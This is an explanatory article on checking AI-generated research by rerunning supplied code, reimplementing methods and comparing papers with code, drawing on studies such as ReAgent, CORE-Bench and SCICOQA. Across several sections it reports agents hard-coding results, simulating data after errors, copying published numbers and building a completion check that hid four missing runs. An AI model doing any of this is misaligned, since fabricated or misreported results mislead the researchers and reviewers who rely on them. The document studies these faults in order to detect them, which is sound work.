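# Checking AI-Generated Research: Rerunning the Supplied Code versus Reimplementing the Method from the Paper

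## What an AI scientist hands over, and three ways to check it

An AI scientist is a system of language-model agents that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and writes a paper about the results. A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with access to tools such as a code editor and a command line. The experiments discussed here run entirely on a computer, such as training a classifier, simulating a material or analysing a dataset.

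*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, gives an agent a scientific paper and a scientist's idea for a follow-up, and requires it to submit the follow-up paper with its code and logs. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the verdicts on all 135 submissions, fifteen from each of nine agents. They point out that a human analyst can answer questions about a report, but an agent's report often reaches people who never see the files behind it.

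A reader can check the paper by rerunning the agent's code, writing new code from the paper's description of the method, or testing the paper's claim with a different experiment. Researchers have used "reproduce" for all three, though the checks need different inputs and hold different things fixed.

### What the agent leaves behind

For each submission to *Into the Unknown*, the public release contains the paper (as a PDF and LaTeX source), the code, the configuration files, the logs and every result file the agent wrote. For some agents, it also contains the full trajectory (the agent's messages and commands in order).

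The code loads the data, trains the model and scores it. Configuration files hold settings such as the learning rate, so that one script can run many variants. Logs are the record a program prints as it runs. In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) want machine-learning conferences to collect logs with every submission, including learning curves, which plot how a model's error changed during training. They use "result file" to mean the model's saved predictions, from which a separate evaluation script computes a metric such as accuracy, while Alfaqeeh and colleagues use it for any machine-written file with values in it, including finished averages. From here on, "supplied code" means the whole repository: scripts, configuration files and whatever outputs the agent saved.

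*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) shows the folder that one AI scientist, Xcientist, builds for each experiment. The folder contains a plan of the experiment in ordered stages, the prepared datasets, the code, a file that maps any copied code to its source repository, a final file of structured results, and a trace of the agent's conversation and tool calls.

An AI scientist can hand over a lot of material. In *Scientist World* (2026), which keeps a full record of AI-run projects, the average project ran 25 experiments in 5.4 hours, with 35 commits (saved versions of the files), six revisions of the method and nearly four of the research idea. So a paper may describe one version of a method while the folder holds traces of half a dozen. The folder may also hold numbers from two dozen experiments, which may or may not be the numbers in the paper's table.

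Other systems hand over much less. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a survey by Ding and colleagues reporting that released AI-scientist systems seldom expose the random seeds, traces and intermediate outputs that a check requires. At the other extreme, *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes a "traceable" level of AI-assisted work. A project at that level publishes its raw data, its analysis and plotting scripts, a change history for every file, the full transcript of prompts, and a log of what the human researcher did without AI. A team has to plan for this from the start.

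### From raw data to a number in a table

Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, divides an experiment into steps that each produce something: a design, an implementation, outcomes, an analysis of the outcomes and an interpretation of the analysis. A small hypothetical paper will illustrate these steps and serve as the example for the rest of the discussion.

Suppose an agent proposes a new regulariser for image classifiers. A regulariser is an extra term in the quantity that training minimises, and its purpose is to stop the network from fitting quirks of the training images. Here training minimises

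L = L_class + λR

where L_class measures classification error on the training images, R is the mean squared size of the activations in the network's last hidden layer, and λ = 0.01 sets how heavily R counts. The paper's one table gives a test accuracy of 91.4% without the regulariser and 92.6% with it, each an average over five training runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The abstract claims that the regulariser raises accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

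Those 1.2 points come from a long series of steps. A script reads the raw image files, resizes them and sets some aside for validation. A training script reads its settings from a configuration file and trains ten networks, five with the extra term and five without. Each network labels 10,000 test images. An evaluation script counts the correct labels and saves ten accuracies to a result file, and another script averages each group of five. The agent then puts the two averages into the table, subtracts one from the other and writes the sentence in the abstract. In Gundersen's terms, the labels are the outcome, the accuracies and the table are the analysis, and the sentence is the interpretation. An error can occur at any of these steps, including the last ones, where the agent is only copying numbers and writing prose.

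### The three checks

A rerun executes the supplied code on the same data and compares the output with the reported numbers. For the regulariser paper, the checker installs the required software, launches the ten training runs from the agent's own configuration and checks whether the averages are 91.4% and 92.6%. Training involves chance, so the averages will rarely match to the last digit. The checker therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference between a reported and a recomputed number that still counts as a match. A rerun can also repeat the scoring without the training. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers run just the evaluation code on saved predictions.

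A reimplementation keeps the data and replaces the code. The checker, a person or another agent, works from a written description of the method without seeing the original code or results. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) set this up for social-science papers by giving agents an extracted description of the methods, the original data and copies of the results tables with the numbers blanked out. In the regulariser case, the checker would receive the formula for R, the value of λ, the network's architecture, the training schedule, the images and a table with two empty cells. The checker has to decide any details the description leaves out, so the design may differ from the original in those places.

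Conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different design, different data or a different measure. A checker might add the same penalty to a network that classifies text, or keep the image classifier and measure its accuracy on photographs from a different source. The checker no longer has the 92.6% figure to match and instead asks whether the regulariser helps at all in the new experiment, and perhaps whether it helps by a similar amount. Running the agent's own scripts on a second image collection is a modest conceptual replication rather than a rerun, because it tests the claim on data the agent did not use.

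### Why the usual words do not settle which check someone ran

People disagree about what "reproducibility" and "replicability" mean, so neither word clearly identifies one of these checks. In the early 1990s Jon Claerbout, who worked on seismic data, and others began to use "reproducible research" for studies that came with all their data and code, so that anyone could regenerate the figures. Computer scientists later adopted the reverse usage. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) began to badge its articles as "replicated" if another team had obtained the result with the authors' own artifacts, and "reproduced" if that team had built its own. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two meanings to match usage in other sciences, so a "replicated" badge from April 2020 has a different meaning from one issued that June.

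The US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines "reproducibility" as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and "replicability" as getting consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. Running new code on old data doesn't exactly fit either definition. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, describe a similar problem that Patil and colleagues had with their own definition. A team found the original code and data incomplete or incorrect, wrote new code and recovered the original results, but still had not "reproduced" the study in the technical sense.

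Dreber and Johannesson (2023), in *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics*, call this middle case recreate reproducibility. It is one of five types they distinguish, all of which they kept in the journal version (Dreber and Johannesson, 2025). Gundersen sorts reproductions by what the original team shares. In *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023), R4 means that the second team has text, code and data, and R3 means that it has only text and data. Gundersen doubts that a different test of the same hypothesis is reproduction, and says it more closely resembles corroboration.

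| Source | Rerun (same code, same data) | Reimplementation (new code, same data) | Conceptual replication (new design, data or measure) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACM, until May 2020 | replicated | reproduced | no separate term |
| ACM, since May 2020 | reproduced | replicated | no separate term |
| National Academies | reproducibility | fits neither definition exactly | replicability, if the data are new |
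| Gundersen | reproducibility, type R4 | reproducibility, type R3 | corroboration; interpretation reproducibility if only the analysis changes |
| Dreber and Johannesson | computational reproducibility | recreate reproducibility | conceptual replicability; direct replicability if only the data change; robustness reproducibility if only the analysis changes |

Recent machine-learning papers have not settled on the terms in any row of the table. *RecourseBench* (2026), following a scheme by Pineau and colleagues, calls a method "robust" when someone has reimplemented it on the original data, whereas Dreber and Johannesson use "robustness" for trying alternative analyses. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) uses "conceptual reproducibility" for an independent implementation, but the economists' similar term "conceptual replicability" refers to a different experiment on new data. When a paper reports that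 an agent "reproduced" a result, readers can be sure what that means only by looking up which code and which data the agent had.

### Six kinds of fault

The claim about the regulariser could be wrong, or weaker than it looks, in several ways.

1. A number that the described run did not produce. Sometimes no run produced it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, list hard-coded results among the faults of agent-written work: figures that the agent typed into a script or template. In other cases the value exists in the agent's files but belongs to another run, metric or condition, which makes it a wrong-source number. If 92.6% were the accuracy of the best seed and the table presented it as the average of five, it would be one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who found wrong-source numbers to be much the commoner kind in their sample, give a real case. One agent's paper reported 0.1000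 as the result for a certain encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the entry whose wording fits best is a configuration setting. They are careful about values that appear nowhere in the files, since an agent may have computed a number and not saved it.

2. Code that differs from the text, or a paper-code discrepancy: a meaningful conflict between the method in the paper and the method in the code. The examples in Shen and colleagues include a component whose algorithm departs from its description, a component that exists in the code but never runs, and synthetic data in place of the dataset that the paper names. In the hypothetical paper, the script might compute R over the first layer instead of the last.

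3. Hidden preprocessing, a step that the code applies to the data and the paper does not mention. The agent's script might drop the 300 blurriest test images before scoring. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that they have seen authors leave out difficult samples in this way. The text contains no false statement about the step, because it contains no statement about it.

4. Dependence on an unstated choice. Every description leaves some decisions open, if only for lack of space, and the code settles each of them one way where another implementer could settle it differently. Does the agent rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1? Most such choices are harmless. The fault arises when the 1.2 points appear under one choice and vanish under another. Gundersen and colleagues collected 41 design decisions from the literature that can change an experiment's conclusion. Even a random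 seed can matter a great deal: Desai and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which sixteen training runs of one small network, with identical settings but different seeds, ended at accuracies between 8.6% and 99.0%.

5. A shared flaw, which is present in both the code and the written description, so that the two agree and are both wrong. Suppose the paper states openly that the agent tried ten values of λ and kept the one with the highest test accuracy, and the code does just that. The test images then helped to choose the method that they were supposed to judge, and the regulariser's score is probably too high. An unfair comparison can work the same way. Gundersen and colleagues describe researchers who tune their favoured algorithm carefully and the baseline hardly at all. An agent could do this, and report it accurately.

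6. A claim that holds only in the setting tested. The gain of 1.2 points may be genuine for this network and these images, and disappear with a larger network or another dataset. Text, code and numbers are then all in order, and the fault lies in an abstract that claims the regulariser "raises accuracy" without adding where. Gundersen notes that many datasets are biased, and recommends running an experiment on several of them for that reason.

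## Rerunning the supplied code

A checker can rerun the supplied code without understanding the method or reading much of the paper beyond its tables, so rerunning is probably the easiest of the three checks to automate.

### The procedure

The checker first rebuilds the software environment, which includes the operating system, the version of Python or R, and every library that the scripts load. If the agent supplied a container (a packaged copy of the whole system), this can take one command. Otherwise the checker has to work out the versions from the code, and many reruns have problems at this step. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents the code and data of 54 published papers. The archives often lacked dependencies or contained file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Some obstacles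 are unrelated to the research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a training script that crashed because its folder's name exceeded a 108-byte limit in the operating system.

Next the checker obtains the data and any trained weights, which are the numbers a network has learned, usually saved in a file called a checkpoint. Download links can stop working, and a file with the right name may have the wrong contents, so it helps to open each file.

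Before running anything, the checker deletes the outputs that the agent saved. Otherwise a script may load an old result file instead of computing a new one, and a checker that is itself an agent may read the answer from the saved files. This happened on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to rerun the code of published papers and answer questions about the results. Nadgir and colleagues found that in 20 of the 45 tasks in its hardest version, an agent could take the answer from an existing file or get it with a trivial operation such as counting rows.

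An agent that reruns code should not see the paper's results. In one CORE-Bench run, a broken link left the data folder empty, and the agent searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experimental condition. Alizadeh and colleagues tested how access to the paper affects agents, using ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Without the paper, Claude Code and Codex (coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI) recognised all ten as impossible. When they also had the paper's PDF, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting a failure. The PDF did help with ordinary tasks, reducing the share of papers on which Codex gave no answer from 27.0% to 5.6%. Giving the agent the paper with its results blanked out would probably keep most of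 that benefit.

The checker then runs the scripts and repairs whatever breaks, but needs a rule for repairs that would change the experiment. ReAgent, the automated auditor that Shen and colleagues built for agent-written papers, may correct a file path or an environment setting but may not change the method. On CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 95.2% of runs where they diagnosed a problem and fixed it directly, and in 67.8% of runs where they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where both strategies occurred, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because agents rewrite code on harder tasks. A checker who rewrites the code is also no longer testing the supplied code.

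Cutting the experiment down to save computing time is risky for the same reason. For one repository in Shen and colleagues' sample, the reported AUROC of a classifier (a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones) rose from 99.31 to 99.42. Codex ran a simplified version and concluded that the improvement could not be verified. ReAgent ran the full official evaluation and got 99.42.

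Finally, the checker compares the output with the reported numbers and records the rerun as matched, mismatched or blocked. A mismatch means that the code ran as intended and gave a different number. A rerun is blocked if missing or broken data, weights or dependencies prevent it from finishing. The two are easy to confuse, as another of Shen and colleagues' cases shows. An agent had reported a PSNR (a measure of image quality in decibels) of 32.24, from a pipeline that optimised over seven random seeds. ReAgent could run only the last stage, the evaluation, because the checkpoint that the earlier stages needed was a web page saved under the name of a weights file. The evaluation gave 30.66, which could be mistaken for evidence that the agent had exaggerated its result. ReAgent recorded the case as blocked because the full pipeline had never run, which leaves open whether 32.24 was right.

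### Three depths of rerun

The PSNR case also shows that "we reran the code" can mean quite different amounts of work, because a checker can start from the agent's saved outputs, its saved weights or the raw data.

| Depth | What the checker keeps | What the checker runs | What remains untested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputing the tables | saved predictions or scores | scoring, averaging and table scripts | where the saved outputs came from |
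| Rerunning the evaluation | saved weights | the trained model on the test data, then the scoring | how the agent obtained the weights |
| Full rerun | raw data | everything, including data preparation and training | whether the code does what the paper describes |

Recomputing the tables takes seconds and catches many errors. If the agent reported the best seed's 92.6% as the average of five seeds, averaging the five accuracies in the result file gives a different number. Training the ten networks again would not help catch this kind of error, where a reported number comes from the wrong source.

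Rerunning the evaluation catches a result file that the saved weights do not produce, such as one from an earlier version of the method. But if the weights came from an undisclosed procedure, such as training on the test images, the evaluation would still return 92.6%. Only a full rerun regenerates the weights, and even that will not reveal the problem if the training script also reads the test images, because the new weights will benefit in the same way.

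Starting in the middle of a pipeline can also cause false alarms. One CORE-Bench task involved a bootstrap, which resamples the data at random. The script set its random seed once, at the top. Nadgir and colleagues report that agents that ran the bootstrap on its own skipped that line and got a different answer each time. A mismatch in a partial rerun is therefore a reason to rerun from an earlier step before accusing anyone.

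### Why an honest rerun can give a different number

Randomness in training comes from the starting weights, the order of the images and often random cropping or flipping of the images. A fixed seed makes these choices repeatable if the script sets it for every library that draws random numbers.

Hardware can
 cause small differences even when the seed is fixed. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition can vary between runs or processor models. Computers round after each addition, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. Over many training steps, these differences can grow until two networks with the same seed give different predictions for some test images.

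Library versions can matter more, since a new version may change a default setting or an algorithm. One CORE-Bench task required reading a true positive rate off a curve. The code produced a different rate under Python 3.12 with recent libraries than under the original Python 3.6.

Results from language models also vary between runs because a model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each coding agent three times on the same 221 tasks. Claude Code's accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 94.5%, and Codex's from 58.4% to 65.3%. If a paper reported the best of those Codex runs, a rerun of the same code could score about seven points lower. The company that hosts the model may also update or withdraw it, and the software around the model affects results too. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher on CORE-Bench with one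 version of Codex's command-line program than with a later one.

### Setting the tolerance

The natural way to set the tolerance is to run the code several times and see how much the result moves. Suppose the reported number is an average over m runs, and the checker makes n runs with fresh seeds, whose standard deviation is s. A reasonable tolerance around the checker's own average is

T = t × s × √(1/m + 1/n)

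where t is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The two fractions under the root allow for the luck in the agent's average and in the checker's. If the reported number comes from a single run, m is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary 95% prediction interval, the kind of interval that CORE-Bench uses for grading.

Say the checker trains five networks with the regulariser and gets 92.1, 92.4, 92.2, 92.7 and 92.1. The average is 92.3 and s is 0.255. For five runs, t is 2.776, so

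T = 2.776 × 0.255 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.45

The reported 92.6 is within the tolerance, at 0.3 from the checker's average, so it counts as a match. With only three reruns and the same spread, t would be 4.303 and the tolerance would be 0.80.

The paper's claim, though, is about the gain of 1.2 points. Suppose the five reruns without the regulariser average 91.5, with the same spread. Both averages then match the paper's, but the gain in the rerun is only 0.8. Applying the same reasoning to the gain, with the spread estimated from all ten reruns, gives a tolerance of about 0.53. The gain therefore matches too, as would any gain between roughly 0.7 and 1.7. When the tolerance is nearly half the size of the effect, a match is weak evidence that the effect is as large as the paper claims. Running more seeds would narrow the tolerance.

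The formula assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve and that the agent's runs varied about as much as the checker's. Even then, one correctly reported number in twenty will fall outside the tolerance, so a paper with forty numbers should produce about two false alarms. The formula also assumes fresh seeds. If the checker reuses the agent's seeds, the results should be much closer, and the checker can get the right s by running the same seed several times.

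If a script returns exactly the same value every time, s is zero and the formula allows no difference, not even from rounding. Nadgir and colleagues found grading errors in seven CORE-Bench tasks. In some, an agent gave the full accuracy from a text file, while the answer key held the rounded value from a figure. They widened the intervals to allow for rounding and tiny numerical differences. A checker can allow for rounding by adding half a unit in the last reported digit to the permitted difference, which is 0.05 for 92.6.

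A few identical runs do not prove that a script is deterministic, either. CORE-Bench ran the code for one task three times and got the same answer each time. Years later, several agents "failed" that task without any visible mistake, and two more runs of the code showed that the answer varied.

### What reruns expose, and what stops them

A full rerun will usually reveal reported numbers that the supplied code cannot produce, including numbers that no run produced, numbers from an older version of the code, and numbers that the agent copied wrongly. Rerunning the code on another computer or with other seeds also shows whether the result depends on the original ones. If a regulariser helps with the agent's five seeds but has no effect with five others, the original gain was probably luck.

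All this requires the checker to have the files. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed what 24 automated research systems had released. They found code for 20 (83%) and prompts for 17 (71%), but random seeds or execution traces for only nine (38%). Excluding the two systems that predate language-model agents raises the last figure only to 41%. A checker can still run code without its seeds, but has to allow for the full variation in results between seeds. If the rerun gives a worse result, the checker cannot tell whether the rerun was unlucky or the agent picked the reported number out of many.

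The survey's figures are rough. One person coded the systems, though a second coder agreed on 90% of the artifact labels in a sample of ten. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether any repository runs, so at most 83% of these systems have code a stranger could execute, and the true share may be a good deal lower. For *EXP-Bench*, a benchmark of 461 research tasks, Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran agent-written code in a clean copy of the environment. Code from the best-performing combination of agent and model executed in only 15.0% of the tasks they checked. Those models were from early 2025, and current ones write much better code.

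### How well agents rerun code now

Agents have very quickly become better at rerunning code. When CORE-Bench appeared in 2024, the best agent answered 19% of the hardest tasks correctly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested many models on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% and GPT-5 scored 26.7% with CORE-Bench's own scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

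By June 2026 the benchmark could no longer separate the leading agents. Nadgir and colleagues removed tasks with shortcuts or errors that they could not repair and added new ones, for a total of 39. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39, and several agents based on OpenAI models solved 38. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, scores ranged from 84% to 100%. Results still depended on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the 39 tasks in Codex but only 51.3% in the scaffold that Opus 4.6 used for its perfect score.

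Results in social science are similar, but the gap between agents is wider. Claude Code got 93.4% of Alizadeh and colleagues' tasks right, and Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Much of the difference came from broken environments. Claude Code repaired all of them, while Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of tasks.

These scores are little guide to how often published code works, because both benchmarks selected for working code. CORE-Bench included only code that its builders had managed to run. Alizadeh and colleagues kept only tasks that gave identical results in three manual runs, apart from the ten impossible ones. To test agents on less strictly selected papers, Nadgir and colleagues chose 20 without first confirming that the results could be reproduced. They had five people rerun one result from each paper, with or without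 an agent. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything on its own once the human had started it. The study had no verified answers to compare against, so it measured how much of the work was completed, not whether the results were correct.

An agent's confidence does not help in deciding which reruns to trust. Across repeated runs on CORE-Bench, five agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell when commands had failed during a run, although those failures were unrelated to whether the final answer was right.

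### Why faulty code can pass

A rerun compares the output of the code with the numbers in the paper. Both come from the same scripts, so a fault in the scripts affects both equally. If a script that tests a regulariser always prints "92.6", however the networks perform, every rerun will match the 92.6 reported in the paper.

Kon and colleagues describe an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had to test whether a system for detecting objects around vehicles still works when the vehicles' recorded positions are slightly off. The agent wrote a plausible evaluation program, but it also wrote a shell script that ran this program and then created result files with fixed precision values for each level of error. Deleting the saved outputs would not have helped, because the script would have written them again.

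Rerunning the code may also fail to expose placeholder data. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code carry out experiments for ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of them, the reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. Judging by the execution logs, the agent generated simulated results when it hit an error or could not install a dependency. It did so despite explicit instructions not to fabricate anything. A script that simulates results will simulate them again when a checker reruns it. The results will be identical if the script fixes the seed, and otherwise they will probably still fall within a tolerance set from repeated runs of that script.

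An automated reviewer with access to the code and logs flagged the eight cases. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, caught fewer, and did so by noticing implausible values, such as a random baseline that scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The 80% figure is not a reliable estimate for current systems, because it comes from only ten tasks and a model that is now old, also Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

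Code can also run without errors but carry out a different experiment from the one in the paper. Kon and colleagues scored both whether code executed and whether it did what the experiment required. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.2% of the implementations they tried to run executed, but only 14.9% both executed and met the requirements. With Amazon's Nova Pro, the figures were 26.8% and zero.

A checker can catch the crudest of these faults by changing something that should affect the result. Setting λ to zero should lower the accuracy to about 91.4%, and shuffling the training labels should lower it to chance. A hard-coded 92.6 will not change. This test does little to catch code that computes a real result with the wrong method, such as penalizing the first layer instead of the last, because λ and the labels affect that result too.

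### ReAgent: reruns of 96 agent-written papers

The best measurement so far of how often a matching rerun hides a fault of this kind comes from Shen and colleagues' test of ReAgent. They took the 188 repositories released from AutoSOTA, an automated research system, each of which should contain a report, the code and experimental results. They could not audit nearly half of them. Three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 depended on an unavailable dataset or checkpoint, which left 96 to audit.

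ReAgent works in two stages. In the static stage, which runs no code, it lists the paper's claims with the datasets, settings and numbers for each. It then finds the matching parts of the repository, notes conflicts and lists the experiments to run. In the dynamic stage, one agent plans each rerun and assesses the evidence, while another prepares the environment and executes the code. To grade ReAgent, the researchers audited all 96 repositories. Three Claude models suggested possible conflicts between paper and code, and three of the researchers confirmed or rejected each one. They also examined the rerun logs and repeated failed reruns by hand where necessary.

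The manual audit found static inconsistencies in 28 of the 96 repositories. The most common problem was an algorithm that differed substantially from its description, with ten cases. Seven cases involved leakage, where test data or labels had influenced training, tuning or the choice of seed. Four cases involved code that did not use the stated hyperparameters (settings such as λ), and another four lacked a component described in the paper. One repository contained a component that never ran, one had hard-coded results, and none had an invented dataset. Six further problems were milder, such as missing dependencies or undocumented settings. The seven main types add up to only 27 cases, so at least one of the 28 repositories must have been counted only for a milder problem.

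Thirty-three repositories reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of them had a static inconsistency, leaving 25 that matched both their numbers and their description. A checker who relied on reruns alone would have approved all 33. Static inconsistencies affected 24% of the repositories that reproduced (8 of 33) and 32% of those that did not (20 of 63), a difference that could easily be chance with numbers this small. On this evidence, a successful rerun is very weak evidence that the code carries out the method in the paper.

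One repository reported reducing the error of a method for estimating treatment effects from 0.1829 to 0.1539 on IHDP, a standard dataset. According to the paper, the improvement came from adding propensity features, which express how likely each person was to receive the treatment. The code instead added features from an S-learner, a single model that takes the treatment as one of its inputs and predicts the outcome with and without it. The code runs, and its output doesn't show the substitution. A reader who adopted propensity features because of the paper would be relying on an experiment that nobody had done. ReAgent's static stage caught this substitution, and it caught seven of the eight repositories that had reproduced their numbers despite an inconsistency.

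Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with Codex and with Static-Audit, a version of an earlier tool for finding flaws in automated research. All three used GPT-5.4. The percentages they report convert into these counts:

| | Static-Audit | Codex | ReAgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repositories flagged as inconsistent | 94 | 66 | 39 |
| of which truly inconsistent (out of 28) | 28 | 19 | 23 |
| Static verdict correct (out of 96) | 30 (31.25%) | 40 (41.67%) | 75 (78.13%) |
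| Experiments run to completion | – | 58 (60.42%) | 73 (76.04%) |
| Rerun verdict correct | – | 76 (79.17%) | 87 (90.63%) |
| Both verdicts correct | – | 34 (35.42%) | 68 (70.83%) |

Static-Audit, which was designed to look for other faults, found every inconsistent repository, but only by flagging almost every repository. ReAgent is clearly better than both baselines, but 16 of its 39 alarms were false. Its accuracy was 78.1%, only 7.3 percentage points above the 70.8% that would come from labeling all 96 repositories consistent, which would be correct for 68 of them. Its static stage is useful because it found 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories while leaving a person only 39 to check.

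The rerun verdicts are more accurate, but the 90.6% does not show how well ReAgent distinguishes a wrong number from a missing file. Shen and colleagues scored only "matched" as positive and grouped mismatched, blocked and otherwise unreproduced cases as negative. This matters for the 63 repositories whose results were not reproduced. Most of the failures that the researchers analysed came from broken evaluation pipelines and missing files, so the 63 should not all be counted as false results.

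ReAgent also tests only whether a paper and its repository agree, so a flaw present in both can go undetected. The audit's biggest limitation is probably its sample, which comes entirely from AutoSOTA and excludes the 92 least complete repositories. The researchers could find no other system that had released papers with code on this scale. Rates from one system may not carry over to another. Eight of the ten experiments in MLR-Bench relied on invented data, while the audit found no fabricated datasets in the 96 AutoSOTA repositories it covered.

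## Comparing the paper with the code and logs

A checker who has the supplied code can also compare it with the paper without running anything. ReAgent's static stage does this for descriptions of the method, and it caught most of the conflicts that had been hidden when reruns matched the paper's results. A full comparison checks both that every statement about the method agrees with the code and that every reported number comes from the right entry in a result file.

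### Matching statements to code

The checker first splits the paper's description of the method into statements that can each be checked separately. For the regulariser paper, these would include "R uses the last hidden layer", "λ is 0.01", "each average covers five seeds" and perhaps a few dozen more. For each statement, the checker looks for the code that implements it and records whether the code agrees with the statement, conflicts with it or leaves it out. This usually requires following function calls and reading configuration files. For example, a default of λ = 0.1 in the training script doesn't matter if the configuration for the reported runs sets it to 0.01. The code may also contain a correct function for R that the training loop never calls.

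The checker then lists the steps in the code that could affect the results and looks for each one in the paper. A checker who only searched the code for steps described in the paper could miss the line that drops the 300 blurriest test images, because the paper doesn't mention it.

Logs help the checker verify statements about what the agent ran, such as the number of seeds. The checker should compare the logged runs with the paper or the original plan, not with the agent's own list of completed work. In one submission to *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built a completion check from the script's list, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

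An early AI-written paper shows what a careful reading can find. In 2025, Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) reports that one paper averaged 6.33 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold, and that the company withdrew it after review, as it had agreed beforehand.

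That paper also tests a regulariser that penalises large changes in a network's internal representation from one time step to the next. The network is an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), who built the system, inspected the paper and its code and found that the penalty applied to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each item before the LSTM processes it. The text was unclear enough that readers could think the penalty applied to the hidden state, and one workshop reviewer, who gave the paper a 7, summarised the method that way. Rerunning the code would not have helped, because it returns the same numbers however a reader understands the text.

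The wording was ambiguous rather than plainly false, but someone who built on the paper could easily have regularised the wrong part of the network. Yamada and colleagues also found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test sets, which matters because the paper is about how well networks handle combinations they have not seen. Neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap.

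### How many conflicts a language model finds

Inspection by experts is slow, so Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, measured how well language models do it. To count as a paper-code discrepancy in their dataset, a conflict has to change the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics, so that the code does not faithfully reproduce the published method. They exclude ordinary bugs, as well as routine details such as a small term that keeps a denominator away from zero. They also exclude default settings that differ from the paper, provided that a user can select the paper's values. Their discrepancies come in three types:

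| Type | Conflict | Example in the regulariser paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | the code does something other than what the paper describes | R uses the first hidden layer instead of the last |
| Paper omission | the code has an important step that the paper leaves out | a script drops the 300 blurriest test images |
| Code omission | the paper describes a step that the code lacks | the paper mentions random cropping, but no script crops anything |

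The researchers collected real cases from two sources where people had already reported problems. One was GitHub, where users post "issues" about a repository's code. A small language model reduced 10,636 issues from 1,890 repositories to 232 candidates, and the researchers kept 59. The other was a set of 171 papers reporting attempts to reproduce earlier work. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from these, and the researchers kept 65. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked every case against the paper and code, and a person decided the cases where the models disagreed. This left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers, of which a little over half were differences.

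The 543 synthetic cases come from another 204 papers. GPT-5 edited each paper's code so that it no longer matched the text. Nearly half of the cases are from fields outside computer science, such as physics and statistics, where the researchers had found hardly any real reports.

Each of 22 models received a whole paper and its code in one prompt and was asked to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic ones, but it had also written them. Even the real ones may be easier to find than average, because someone had already noticed and reported each one.

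Precision, the share of reported discrepancies that are genuine, is harder to measure, because a model may find a real conflict that nobody had recorded. Baumgärtner and Gurevych therefore examined 224 unrecorded reports on 20 papers by hand. Of these, 94.1% were valid for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85.7% for GPT-5 and 67.0% for GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model. Adding the valid and non-trivial ones to the known cases gave a pool of 129 discrepancies, on which they scored the three models again:

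| Model | Precision | Recall (share of the pool found) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

These recall figures are probably too high, because much of the pool came from the same three models. It leaves out any conflict that all three missed and nobody had reported. When one of the better models reported a conflict, it was usually right, but an empty list from it was very weak evidence that there were no conflicts.

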